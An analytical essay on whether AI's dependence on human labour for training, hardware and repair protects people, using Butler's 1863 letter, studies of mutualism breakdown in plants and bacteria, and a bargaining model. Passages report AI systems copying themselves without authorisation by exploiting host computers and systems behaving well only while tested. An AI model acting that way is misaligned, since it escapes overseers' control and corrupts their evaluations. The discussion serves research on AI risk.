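# Human labour as a chokepoint in AI reproduction, and how that dependence erodes

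## What it means for AI to depend on people in order to reproduce

AI systems do not yet make their own successors. People supply much of the data, direct the research, build the chips and data centres, pay for them, and decide which models to run, copy or retire. Some writers think this dependence protects people, because machines that cannot continue without them will have to keep them alive and reasonably healthy. Others expect the dependence to lessen as AI does more of the work. Both ideas appear in a newspaper letter that predates the electronic computer.

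Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius, according to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In the text reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler expected machines to become the superior race, with people standing to them as horses and dogs stand to people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would need us to deliver their young, feed them, mend them when sick, and bury their dead or work the corpses up into new machines. He added that the midwifery would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he wrote that machines would depend on people to reproduce only until they had reproductive organs of their own. He thought people might well develop those organs for them, since human interest lay that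 way, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

The comparison with livestock is weaker than Butler made it sound. People depend on sheep and still eat them. Butler noticed this and answered that machines could not eat us, but that rules out only one harm. Needing a creature is a reason to keep it alive and breeding, but it doesn't determine how well the creature lives or who decides that.

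More than a century later, a physicist and a lawyer described how this dependence could end. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, took computer viruses as an early case. A virus needed a human programmer to write it and, in practice, to change it. They did not think this counted against its being alive, since plenty of organisms cannot exist without others, and they described the relationship as symbiotic. They expected people to keep editing the "genomes" of useful machines for commercial reasons, much as carmakers revise a blueprint, with both sides benefiting. The machines could then take over the editing and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools". This would not require a revolt, because economic incentives give someone a good reason to take each step.

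### One model generation, and what people put into it

AI reproduction is the making of further AI systems, in either of two ways. A developer can train a successor with new weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up a model and can be stored in a file. Or someone can copy an existing weights file and run it on more machines. Neither implies that any model wants to reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that systems whose behaviour leads to more copies will become more common whatever they intend. Training a new frontier model takes a large organisation months of work, while copying one takes about as long as moving a file and finding a free machine. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

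Each generation of a large language model begins with data, which includes text, code and images that people made and a growing share that earlier models generated. Raters also compare answers, and specialists write worked solutions and the rules for marking them, so that training can push the model towards the behaviour its developers want.

Research and engineering come next. Staff choose the model's design, the mix of data and which experiments get compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models). AI systems already do part of this work. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry's reply to critics, discusses one example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. In this research system, a language model rewrites a software agent's code and tests the new version, and the versions that score better produce offspring. The human part has shrunk to the small but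 important task of picking the two sets of coding tests that determine the score.

AI also needs chips and buildings to reproduce. Technicians run the factories that make the processors, electricians wire the data centres, and utilities keep the power on. This input is the slowest to change because buildings and clean rooms improve more slowly than software.

Money and permission are different from labour. An investor, a board, a planning authority or an export official contributes nothing that ends up inside the model, yet any of them may be able to hold up its reproduction. This report therefore distinguishes chokepoints from control points. A chokepoint is an input that AI reproduction needs and cannot get from anyone else. A control point is a step at which a person or body can in practice stop, delay or redirect AI reproduction, whether or not their labour is needed there, as when a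 minister can refuse a licence. Electricians' labour may be a chokepoint for a year without any one electrician being a control point, if the contractor can hire another crew.

Deployment and repair come last. People release the model, assign it servers, patch it, restart it after a failure and eventually switch it off. Repair matters more than it seems to because copies in one lineage (a family of models that share weights or a training recipe) also tend to share infrastructure. A single fault can therefore take them all down together, and people do much of the work to restore them.

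Butler's list of services matches this one fairly well. Even the working up of corpses has a counterpart, since developers train new models on the output of old ones.

Copying an AI system requires no fresh data, no raters and little research. It takes only the file, a machine, electricity and someone's permission or inattention, and even that person may not be needed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), by two theoretical biologists and an AI researcher, cites work in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, and other work in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. So human labour is no longer a chokepoint for copying itself. But the copies still ran on hardware that people had built and powered, and hardware wears out. A lineage that could only copy itself would last only as long as the existing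 machines and the people looking after them.

### Partners who need each other unequally

Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism when each does better than it would without the other. A partner is obligate if it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and facultative if it can. One partner can be obligate while the other is facultative. Maize would soon die out without farmers, because its kernels stay fixed to the cob inside the husk and it cannot scatter its own seed. But people can live without maize, as farmers outside the Americas did until about five hundred years ago.

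Today's models depend on people to reproduce, as the maize does, though this is only an analogy. No AI lineage can complete the full cycle of training, building and repair without people, whereas people lived without large language models as recently as 2010. This gives people, collectively, a strong bargaining position, but two things weaken it.

One difficulty is that "people, taken as a whole" never negotiate. Lo and Zhao argue in evolutionary terms that a lineage may live entirely off human resources and still gain no advantage over its rivals by being good for humans, because a richer and healthier population supports every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. Butler's conjecture therefore needs the extra premise that people direct their help towards the machines that treat them well.

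Human dependence on AI may also not stay facultative, or optional. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes people relying on AI for memory, decisions and coordination until it becomes difficult to function without it. Even if a society could in principle do without such a partner, it might find the transition unbearable, just as most countries could not go back to paper banking next month.

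Mutualisms end in three ways, and each has a plausible parallel in AI, though these parallels are only hypotheses inferred from biology.

In a shift to exploitation, the two parties stay together, but one keeps taking the service while giving back less than the other loses by providing it. With AI, people would keep supplying text, ratings, electricity and repairs but lose more than they gained. A writer who loses commissions to a model trained on their work, and gets no payment or other benefit, is already in roughly this position.

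In partner switching, a new supplier provides the same service. A developer might move the work of rating answers to a cheaper country or give it to another AI system. The answers still get rated, but the old supplier loses whatever leverage it had.

Abandonment goes further, because the user finds another way to meet the need and no longer gets the service from any partner. For example, if a developer trains a model on programming problems where the computer can run each answer to see whether it works, the developer doesn't need to pay people for their opinions of the answers. Farmer and Belin's last stage is also abandonment, since a machine that edits its own design doesn't need a designer.

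Raters lose their jobs whether an AI grader replaces them or grading is abandoned altogether. The difference matters for control, because an AI grader is a new supplier whose owner can raise the price, change the grading or refuse to provide it.

### Breeders or partners

All three readings are odd because the developer, not the model, stops paying the rater or hires a cheaper one. Developers also plan which models will reproduce, whereas neither species in a wild mutualism plans which members of the other will breed. This makes AI look less like a partner and more like livestock.

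Boudry and a fellow philosopher, Simon Friederich, have pressed this point against Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive market meet the three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variations pass to offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build generous ones.

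Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who or what does the selecting, which the conditions leave open. The usual test of domestication is control of reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated: GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and producing variants of itself. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army that breeds AI systems for lethality has also domesticated them in the technical sense.

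This objection is right about the present, and it changes what biology can predict. A wild species drops a partner that reduces its number of offspring, but when a company drops its raters to save money, one group of people is ending its reliance on another, and the model is only what they were working on. The objection also undermines Butler's assumption that human labour and human control go together. A dairy farmer with a fully automated barn needs no milkers but still decides which cows breed. If AI is like livestock, its reproduction could come to need almost no human labour while humans kept control of it.

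For that to hold, people would have to authorise each new model and each copy. Müller and colleagues doubt that they do. Where developers publish weights, thousands of users copy and modify models for their own reasons, and Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that selection by many people is still human selection. This works as a reply about blind evolution but not about control, because no single person can call off a trait that ten thousand independent breeders select. The press release for the original paper by Müller and colleagues, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, calls for "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction, a standard that models with published weights already fail to meet.

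Breeders also need to be able to observe the traits they select for. Müller and colleagues argue that testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, which makes a rare and catastrophic failure hard to find before it happens. A system that can detect a test may also behave well only while it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model must already have selfish motives before it can hide them, so hiding them cannot explain how they arose. This is a fair point, but training might produce such motives by some route other than natural selection, and they grant that their argument does not cover that case. Boudry also observes that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program has no access to anything beyond the board, so no amount of skill at chess would help it resist being switched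 off.

The breeder must also be free to choose. Hendrycks expects competition to remove that freedom gradually, as companies drop human oversight to save money after months of careful checks without an error. If AI systems then run the projects that develop new ones, people have less say in the results. Boudry and Friederich think an AI would design its successors with foresight, so the process would still not be blind selection. That may be right, but the breeder would then be an AI, which matters more for human control than whether selection is blind.

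In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the possibility that the dependence could deepen on both sides, rather than erode, until humans and AI form one evolutionary unit. People would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would serve as the hub for information. Their model is the origin of the complex cell, when two free-living microbes joined and became a single organism. Butler came close to the same idea in 1865, in a second piece for The Press, which described machines as extra limbs of the human body and called it a mistake to treat them as creatures.

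Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that for a merger of this kind the human–AI pair must itself vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, and considers three routes. First, large AI systems might persist and shape human lives without reproducing in the Darwinian sense, which is roughly where Rainey places today's language models. This alone produces no joint unit, because nothing made of both parts has offspring. Second, AI lineages might come to reproduce on their own and then pair up with humans, and each side would then need ways to police the other. Third, children might inherit AI systems. Rainey imagines institutions that give each child a system derived from those its parents used, so that a family and its AI descend together.

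Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and the third route has an obvious timing problem. A human generation lasts about twenty-five years, while developers replace their models roughly every year, so a child could hardly inherit the model. The child might inherit the settings and accumulated records, as Rainey allows, but selection could act on these only if every new model over several human generations read them faithfully.

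Companies could start reproducing sooner. They vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce, and Rainey suggests that AI might change this. If a firm's routines, training methods and ways of deciding were encoded in a portable AI system, an owner could copy the system to a new site and hire new people around it, and the new firm would resemble the original. Franchise chains already do a little of this with manuals and contracts. For this to work, the AI would have to carry enough of the firm for the resemblance to survive a complete change of staff.

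In that case people would still be necessary, but that might not help them much. When the two ancient microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which governs the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey sees no rule in evolutionary theory that the lineage that started the merger must be the one that governs. In the business version, the firm would select, train and keep human workers according to how well they followed the routines the AI gave them.

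## How partnerships between species end: root fungi, paired bacteria and fertilised clover

Mergers like the one that produced the mitochondrion are rare. Most partnerships between species either continue or break up, and biologists study the break-ups partly because pollution and warming may cause more of them. The evolutionary biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues argued in *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) that research on this threat to partnerships had looked at ecology and neglected evolution. They focused on the three endings already described: a shift to exploitation (which they call antagonism), a switch to new partners, and abandonment.

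Judging which ending to expect, and when, requires cases in which a partnership ended and the circumstances can be worked out. The records used here cover 350 million years of seed plants, about eighty generations of laboratory bacteria, and 33 years of some fertilised plots in Michigan.

### Plants that lost their root fungi

Most plants have fungi living in their roots. The most common kind, arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, send fine threads into the soil, as much as 100 metres of thread in a cubic centimetre. The threads collect phosphorus, which hardly moves through soil by itself, along with some nitrogen, water and trace elements. The plant supplies carbohydrates in return. Between 10 and 20 per cent of plant species do not host these fungi, and those species are on widely separated branches of the family tree, so the partnership must have ended more than once.

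Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, set out to count how often plants had lost their root fungi and to explain why. They gathered reports on 3,736 species of seed plant and marked on an existing evolutionary tree whether each species had the fungi. They then used ancestral state reconstruction to infer which ancestors had them. This method assumes that a trait can be gained or lost along each branch at some rate, and searches for the rates that make the pattern among living species most probable. Those rates are then used to calculate the probability that the ancestor at each fork in the tree had the trait. For example, if two sister species lack the fungi and all their cousins have them, one loss in the sisters' common ancestor is usually a better explanation than two separate losses.

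A single rate of change for all plants fitted the data badly, because some groups almost never change and others change often. Werner and colleagues let the rate differ between parts of the tree and compared models with one to five classes of rate, using a score that improves with the fit and worsens with every extra parameter. The model with three classes scored best, though the one with four did nearly as well. About 2,600 of the species are in a class where plants reliably keep the fungi, and about 290 are in a class where plants live without them and stay that way. The remaining 830 or so are in a class where plants gain and lose the partnership easily. Plants that end up permanently without the fungi generally pass through this last class first.

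The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, and most of its descendants have kept them. Werner and colleagues estimate about 25 lasting losses, give or take eight depending on which version of the evolutionary tree they used. This is a minimum, because it counts only plants that lost all of these fungi and left descendants that survive today. It excludes plants that exchanged one such fungus for another, or that supported their fungi less for a few seasons on rich soil.

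### Why a loss lasts only where something replaces it

To explain the 25 losses, Werner and colleagues looked at how else a plant might get scarce nutrients. About 820 of their species had another partner in the roots, either a different kind of fungus or bacteria that turn nitrogen gas into a form plants can use. Another 109 species got nutrients without a helpful partner, by catching insects, living as parasites on other organisms, or growing cluster roots, dense tufts of fine rootlets that extract minerals from very poor soil. A plant that loses its fungi can therefore switch to another root partner or abandon partnership altogether, for example by becoming carnivorous.

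Every plant in the data then has the old fungi only, a replacement only, both, or neither. Werner and colleagues compared two models. In the first, a plant's chance of losing the fungi depends on whether it has a replacement, and in the second, the two are unrelated. The first model scored better by about 429 points, on a scale where a ten-point difference is normally decisive.

Having only the old fungi is a durable state. Plants moved towards it at about ten times the rate at which they dropped the fungi without a replacement. Having only a replacement is also durable, as in pines, which switched to a different group of fungi more than 200 million years ago and have never gone back.

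In the reconstruction, every case of plants with neither root fungi nor a replacement arose within the past 30 million years, including those among the relatives of cabbage. If plants could manage indefinitely with neither, some of these lineages ought to be much older, so most probably die out or take the fungi back. Some may also have a partner nobody had noticed. Researchers found one member of the cabbage family getting phosphate from an unrelated fungus that did not appear in the usual lists. If such partnerships are common, some plants have been wrongly classed as having neither, and the link between loss and replacement is even tighter than it looks.

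Having both partners is also unstable. Werner and colleagues suggest this is because the two supply much the same thing and the plant has to feed them both. Only 131 species in their data combined the old fungi with ectomycorrhizal fungi, the kind found on pines. Many insects, however, keep two sets of bacteria for long periods, perhaps because each set comes to specialise in a different job. Legumes may be a similar case among plants, since root fungi bring mainly phosphorus and root bacteria bring nitrogen. But a pooled analysis of experiments did not generally find that the two together increased growth more than their separate effects would suggest. The instability therefore seems to come from overlap in what the partners supply, rather than simply from having two of them.

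A plant may acquire a replacement for its root fungi first, after which natural selection no longer maintains the genes for hosting them and the partnership decays. Or the plant may lose those genes first, and its lineage then survives only if it finds a replacement quickly. Werner and colleagues found both routes, with neither dominant. A plant with no fungi and no replacement might therefore be on its way to independence or to extinction, and we can't tell which from its present condition.

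Replacements also tend to help most in unusual habitats. Carnivory helps in swamps, cluster roots help in soils with almost no phosphorus, and some of the other fungi cope better with cold. Werner and colleagues hypothesise that this is why the switches happened. If so, a replacement only needs to do better than the old partner in some habitat where the old partner does badly.

The data on root fungi are poor because it is easy to mistake another fungus for the right one or miss it altogether. Werner and colleagues tested this by assuming that a quarter of the reports were wrong in each direction, and their conclusions held. Extinct lineages are a harder problem, because a database of living plants omits them. The link between lasting losses and replacements therefore partly reflects which plants survived. It suggests that plants that lose their fungi without a replacement do not last long,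 but gives no reason to think that plants avoid such losses. The reconstruction also traces only the plants' history, so it cannot show what became of the fungi, or whether some of the switches began because the fungi had turned parasitic.

It is also unclear how good a replacement has to be at the start. New pairings often work badly. In *Rapid compensatory evolution can rescue low fitness symbioses following partner switching*, Sørensen, Wood and colleagues (2021) studied *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that carries hundreds of green algae inside it. They gave it algae from a different strain. In bright light, the new pair grew much more slowly than the original pair, but the difference disappeared within about fifty host generations. Either the hosts had come to carry more algae, which made up for the algae's poor performance, or the algae had become better at using and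 withstanding strong light.

Some mismatched partnerships do not improve, however. Dinges, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Post‐association barrier to host switching maintained despite strong selection*, studied nematode worms that kill caterpillars with help from bacteria. Worms carrying another species' bacteria produced young in 21 per cent of caterpillars, compared with 66 per cent for worms carrying their own. Nine rounds of breeding from the most productive infections brought no improvement. Dinges and colleagues followed only one line of worms, and they think it may have lacked the right mutations. Together, the two experiments suggest that a substitute's poor first results are weak evidence about how it will do later.

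### Two bacteria that fed each other

The plant record is too coarse to show a partnership as it ends. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly caused one to break down in an experiment and observed it. They used two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each with one gene removed. One strain could not make isoleucine and the other could not make methionine, two amino acids that cells need to build proteins. Each strain made the amino acid the other lacked, so the two could grow together in a medium where neither would grow alone. As a control, the researchers used the parent strain, which makes both.

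Every two days the researchers moved a twentieth of each culture into fresh medium, for twenty rounds or about eighty generations. After a few rounds without stress, they added salt to some cultures and p-nitrophenol, a pollutant that damages cell membranes, to others. Each stress condition had 48 populations of pairs, and another 48 populations faced no stress. In the unstressed populations the two strains were still together at the end, and neither had evolved a way to live without the other, or at least not one that gave it an advantage.

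The parent strain coped with the stress, but the paired populations shrank by orders of magnitude. Most of them still recovered, 37 of 48 from salt and 41 of 48 from p-nitrophenol. Theory had suggested that most would die, because a pair in which each strain needs the other is only as hardy as its weaker member. To survive, either both strains would have to adapt to the stress, or one would have to adapt and also become self-sufficient. Either way, the population would need more than one beneficial mutation while it was collapsing. In every recovered population only one strain was left, always the one that had been unable to make isoleucine, and it could now grow without a supply of it.

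Sequencing suggested that the bacteria had evolved ways to work around the missing gene, which they had not regained. In most of the salt populations, the mutations affected an enzyme in the methionine pathway. A minor side reaction of this enzyme produces the compound that the missing enzyme used to supply, and Melero-Jiménez and colleagues think the mutations boosted that reaction. Under p-nitrophenol, the mutations were usually in a gene for making leucine, another amino acid. The details of the chemistry are partly conjecture, but the researchers isolated bacteria with just one of these mutations and confirmed that they could grow without isoleucine. One mutation restored growth almost to the parent strain's level, while others restored much less.

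Many populations survived because one mutation was enough to end their dependence. Dependence had made these doses lethal, so a strain that escaped it could tolerate them without any special defence. Two results support this reading. Bacteria that had recovered from salt did about as well in p-nitrophenol as those that had evolved there, and vice versa. The pairs also grew worse than the parent strain under two other stresses, hydrogen peroxide and an antibiotic. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues do not know exactly why dependence makes cells fragile. Swapping nutrients may require leakier membranes, for instance, but they have not shown this.

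The same partner survived all 78 times, mainly because of a modest advantage in numbers. Before the stress it was two and a half times as numerous as the other, which gave it more chances to produce a useful mutation. Its chemistry may also have allowed more kinds of mutation to work. It does not seem to have been tougher than the other partner.

Each strain could leave this partnership easily because it was one gene away from independence, and its ancestors had lived independently until an engineer intervened. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues expect fewer partnerships to end where living alone doesn't relieve the stress, and a mixture of survivors where both partners can readily live alone. Similarly, the review *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* (2020) presents evidence that lightly dependent partners return to living alone more often than heavily dependent ones. Bacteria that insects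 pass from parent to offspring are among the most dependent. They lose genes over the generations until they can no longer live outside their hosts.

### Clover after 33 years of fertiliser

Salt stresses both partners, whereas fertiliser gives one partner what it used to get from the other. Clover houses bacteria called rhizobia in small nodules on its roots. The rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. If a farmer spreads nitrogen on the field, the clover can get it without giving up carbon, so it needs the rhizobia less.

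At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers have fertilised only one plot in each of six pairs since 1989. In 2022, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026, *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*) took soil from all twelve plots, mixed it with liquid and poured a little onto clover seedlings in a greenhouse. They gave the seedlings no nitrogen, so the experiment measured how much the bacteria from each plot helped a plant that needed them. Seedlings with microbes from the fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less above ground than those with microbes from the unfertilised plots.

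This was partly because the best partner had become scarce. One type of rhizobium dominates clover nodules at this site, and its share of the rhizobia and their close relatives in the fertilised soil was about a third of its share in the unfertilised soil. The bacteria in the nodules had also become less helpful to the clover. Rhizobia carry the genes for the partnership on a plasmid, a loop of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. A version of the plasmid that earlier work had linked to less helpful rhizobia was more than 28 times as common in nodules from fertilised soil as in nodules from unfertilised soil.

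Bedwell and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the lost growth between the two causes, and they conclude that scarcity and poor quality each account for roughly half. The model's estimates are closer to two-thirds and one-third, at 0.44 standard deviations of plant growth for scarcity and 0.25 for the poor plasmid, but 48 soil samples are too few to show which effect was larger. The plasmid's effect in the model also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although in a simpler comparison plants whose nodules were full of the poor plasmid were clearly smaller. Both causes probably mattered, and neither obviously outweighed the other.

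Scarcity did harm mostly because some seedlings formed no nodules. This suggests an easy remedy, since even mediocre rhizobia might help a plant that would otherwise have none. But other rhizobia have multiplied in the fertilised soil, and they might crowd out any that a farmer put back.

A count of all the rhizobia would not have revealed the decline. The genus *Rhizobium* was no rarer in the fertilised soil than in the unfertilised soil, because other members of the genus had increased as the beneficial one declined. The beneficial one was still present in 93 per cent of all the samples, from field soil to nodules, so the partnership had lost much of its value without ending.

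The study shows the outcome after 33 years but not how it came about. Clover with plenty of available nitrogen may have stopped cutting off nodules that fixed little nitrogen, so that poor rhizobia were no longer penalised. Grasses and other plants that make better use of fertiliser may have displaced the clover, leaving good rhizobia with fewer hosts. Or the good rhizobia may have been outcompeted in the soil for reasons that had little to do with clover. Bedwell and colleagues cannot yet say which. They also have not shown that the dominant rhizobium carries the bad plasmid, since other strains might carry it.

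Similar effects occur well beyond clover. Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile (2016), in *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, pooled experiments from land and sea on partnerships in which only one partner photosynthesises, such as plants and their root fungi or algae and corals. Almost everywhere, added nutrients helped the photosynthesising partner to the detriment of the other. This fits the Michigan result if the timing is taken into account. A plant may be better off while the nitrogen keeps coming, but the decline of its partners harms it when the nitrogen stops.

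### How often partners turn on each other

In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms found that former partners in mutualisms had gone back to living on their own more often than they had become parasites. Theorists had long expected cheating to ruin mutualisms. They reasoned that a partner that takes the benefit and gives nothing in return should leave more offspring, so cheats should spread until the partnership becomes parasitic or collapses.

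Five years later Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, checked the claim in bacteria. On an evolutionary tree of 350 species they counted 72 changes of lifestyle. Only two led away from mutualism, one into parasitism and one into free living, which is too few to compare. They also examined 14 well-studied partnerships between bacteria and their hosts. Four had broken down, all through the bacteria returning to free living, and all four involved bacteria that already spent much of their time outside a host. None of the bacteria that live only inside their hosts had left the partnership.

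The ecologist Megan Frederickson argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that these partnerships are more stable than their reputation suggests. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), an earlier review she co-wrote, counts a partner as a cheat only if its behaviour leaves it better off than average and the other side worse off than average. Biologists had reported plenty of poor partners, but there was very little evidence that any of them met this test. A more recent model of trade between plants and fungi, *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, offers one reason. In many of its simulations, neither side could change its terms of trade in a way that helped itself and hurt the other. Several older models had assumed that a partner always loses something by giving, which built an incentive to cheat into their results.

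The Michigan rhizobia are a doubtful case by the strict test. Plants whose bacteria carried the poor plasmid grew less, and the plasmid had become common, but nobody has shown that it spread because its carriers benefited from helping the plants less. A plasmid can also spread for reasons unrelated to how much its carriers help clover.

Frederickson's view and the three break-up studies are compatible. Twenty-five lasting losses in 350 million years is a low rate, and the paired bacteria stayed together until someone poisoned them. But this stability is limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, the record may miss short-lived exploitation. Sachs and colleagues accept that turns to parasitism could look rare on the evolutionary tree because the lineages that make them soon die out or change again, and a parasitism that lasted ten thousand years would be invisible on that scale. Second,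 whatever keeps a partnership stable can fail. Legumes give more to nodules that supply nitrogen and less to those that don't, and the bobtail squid does something similar with the glowing bacteria it houses. Biologists call any loss imposed on an uncooperative partner a sanction. If fertiliser did lead clover to stop imposing sanctions, the partnership was stable only as long as enforcing it benefited the plant.

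### Four predictions for AI

The inference from these organisms to AI could fail even if all the biology is right. In this analogy, the plant, or the surviving strain of bacteria, stands for an AI lineage together with the company that develops it, and the fungus stands for the people who supply one particular kind of labour. Unlike a plant, the company can look ahead.

If the comparison holds, AI's dependence on a given kind of human labour will end for good only where a substitute works. Companies may well let people go too early, to save money or because a demonstration impressed them, just as some plants lost their fungi before they had a replacement. But a company that does this should soon have to find a substitute, hire people again, or fall behind competitors that kept theirs. The prediction would be wrong if a kind of labour disappeared, nothing took over its function, and the next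 several generations of models were no worse. It needs a time limit because plants with neither fungi nor a replacement have lasted for millions of years, and a forecast that allowed that long could never be proved wrong. Dependence should also end permanently more often in AI than in plants, because companies can plan ahead. A company can pay for a bad substitute for years while engineers improve it, whereas a plant has to live on whatever its substitute provides.

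Mixed arrangements, where people and AI systems provide the same service side by side, should be transitional to the extent that their work overlaps, because the company is paying twice for the same thing. If human checkers and an AI checker find the same mistakes, a company has good reason to drop whichever is more expensive. If people find mistakes that the AI misses, the arrangement could last as long as the insects' two sets of bacteria have. Judging whether people's involvement will last therefore requires knowing what they contribute that the AI doesn't. A company may also keep a redundant person because a law requires it or a manager wants a backup, reasons that have no equivalent in a plant's roots.

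Shocks should favour whichever partner can manage without the other. At the moment that is people, so a war or financial crash that cut the two off from each other would stop AI reproduction first. This advantage shrinks as AI gains independence, meaning the share of its full output that an AI system could produce with no human contribution. The bacteria suggest that independence measured in normal times could be misleading. The surviving strain could not live alone before the stress came, but it was only one step from being able to, and it had a great many chances to take that step. Similarly, a company that suddenly lost part of its staff might give its AI systems work that nobody had bothered to hand over before, even if they did it badly at first. But this works only when the step is short, and a missing chip factory can't be worked around the way a missing gene can.

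When what partners provide becomes plentiful from another source, the partners should get worse before they disappear. For AI, the equivalent of fertiliser would be cheap, plentiful machine-made text, answers and judgements. While that supply lasted, companies would have less reason to pay for excellent human work or weed out careless work. Skilled people would leave, fewer newcomers would train to replace them, and those who remained might get worse at the job. Headcounts could hide this, just as a count of all rhizobia would have hidden the decline of the good one. The loss would become obvious only when the machine-made supply proved inadequate and companies turned back to people, just as the rhizobia's decline became obvious when clover was grown in pots without nitrogen. The Michigan plots are better evidence that partners get worse than that they disappear, because the good rhizobium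 is still there after 33 years and nobody knows whether another 33 would eliminate it.

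## A bargaining model: when being needed protects people

Butler thought machines would need people and would therefore treat them kindly. The studies of root fungi and clover help predict when one partner will drop another, but we learn little from them about how well the dropped partner lives until then. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats this as a bargaining problem and works out how much being needed protects a partner.

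In the paper, Mohseni responds to several hopeful views of how people will fare alongside AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson relies on laws that both people and AI accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni takes all three views to imply that people will do well whatever the AI's goals are. He argues that this stops being true as AI grows more capable, and that how people fare then depends on alignment, which here means how much weight the AI gives to their welfare.

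### What people had before, and what they get if talks fail

Suppose a village lives off its own fields, and a mining company arrives upstream. The company wants workers, and it can divert the river. If talks fail, the village can grow perhaps half as much as before. The villagers are then better off accepting a contract that gives them 60 per cent of their old living, and the company gains too. Nobody has used force, yet the villagers are much poorer than if the company had never come.

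Economists call what a party gets if talks fail its disagreement point. Its baseline is what it would have if the other party did not exist. Biologists call a relationship mutualism when each species does better than its baseline, but bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. In the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. A later version gives more weight to the gain of the side with more bargaining power.

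### The payoffs

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. The two sides need not literally negotiate, as long as each can affect what the other gets. The AI's payoff summarises what its behaviour reliably promotes and implies nothing about its inner life.

People's payoff is

H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources helps a little less than the last. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gives a baseline of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can regain their old position with less than everything. The share that does this is 1/s, and "break-even share" is a convenient name for it.

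People also need some minimum share to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going, which can be called the upkeep share. If they get at least that much, the AI's output is

G(x) = κ(1 − x)

where κ (kappa) is its capability, the output it gets from each unit of resources. If they get less, its output falls to θκ(1 − x). The fraction θ (theta) is the AI's independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing by doing without them.

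The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and people's payoff:

A(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + αH(x)

The weight α (alpha) is its alignment. An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only to pay for what they supply.

The bargaining depends on two more quantities. The first is the fraction of their baseline that people lose if talks fail, either through fighting or because the AI seizes land and energy or outbids them for it. The second is bargaining power, p, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers advantages such as patience and speed.

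### How far exchange can go

Take an AI with no alignment at all. If it cooperates with people and leaves them a share x, it gets κ(1 − x). If it does without them and keeps everything, it gets κθ. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will leave people is just under 1 − θ. People, for their part, need more than the break-even share to be better off than before, and at least the upkeep share to be of any use. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

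θ < 1 − (the larger of the upkeep share and the break-even share)

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. If their upkeep takes less than that, exchange can work only while the AI's independence, the share of its full output it could produce without people, is below 0.75. For example, suppose the AI could produce 1,000 with people's help and all the resources. If it leaves people a quarter of the resources, it produces 750 with their help. At an independence of 0.6, it would produce only 600 alone, so a deal is possible. At 0.8, it would produce 800 alone, so a deal would leave it with 50 less.

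The result would be the same with a capability of 10 or 10 million, because capability multiplies what the AI gets both with and without people, and so cancels out. Even an enormously powerful AI could gain from keeping people above their baseline if it still needed them for half its output. A weak AI that needed nobody would have no reason to do so. This matters when judging how secure people are, because tests of AI mostly measure capability.

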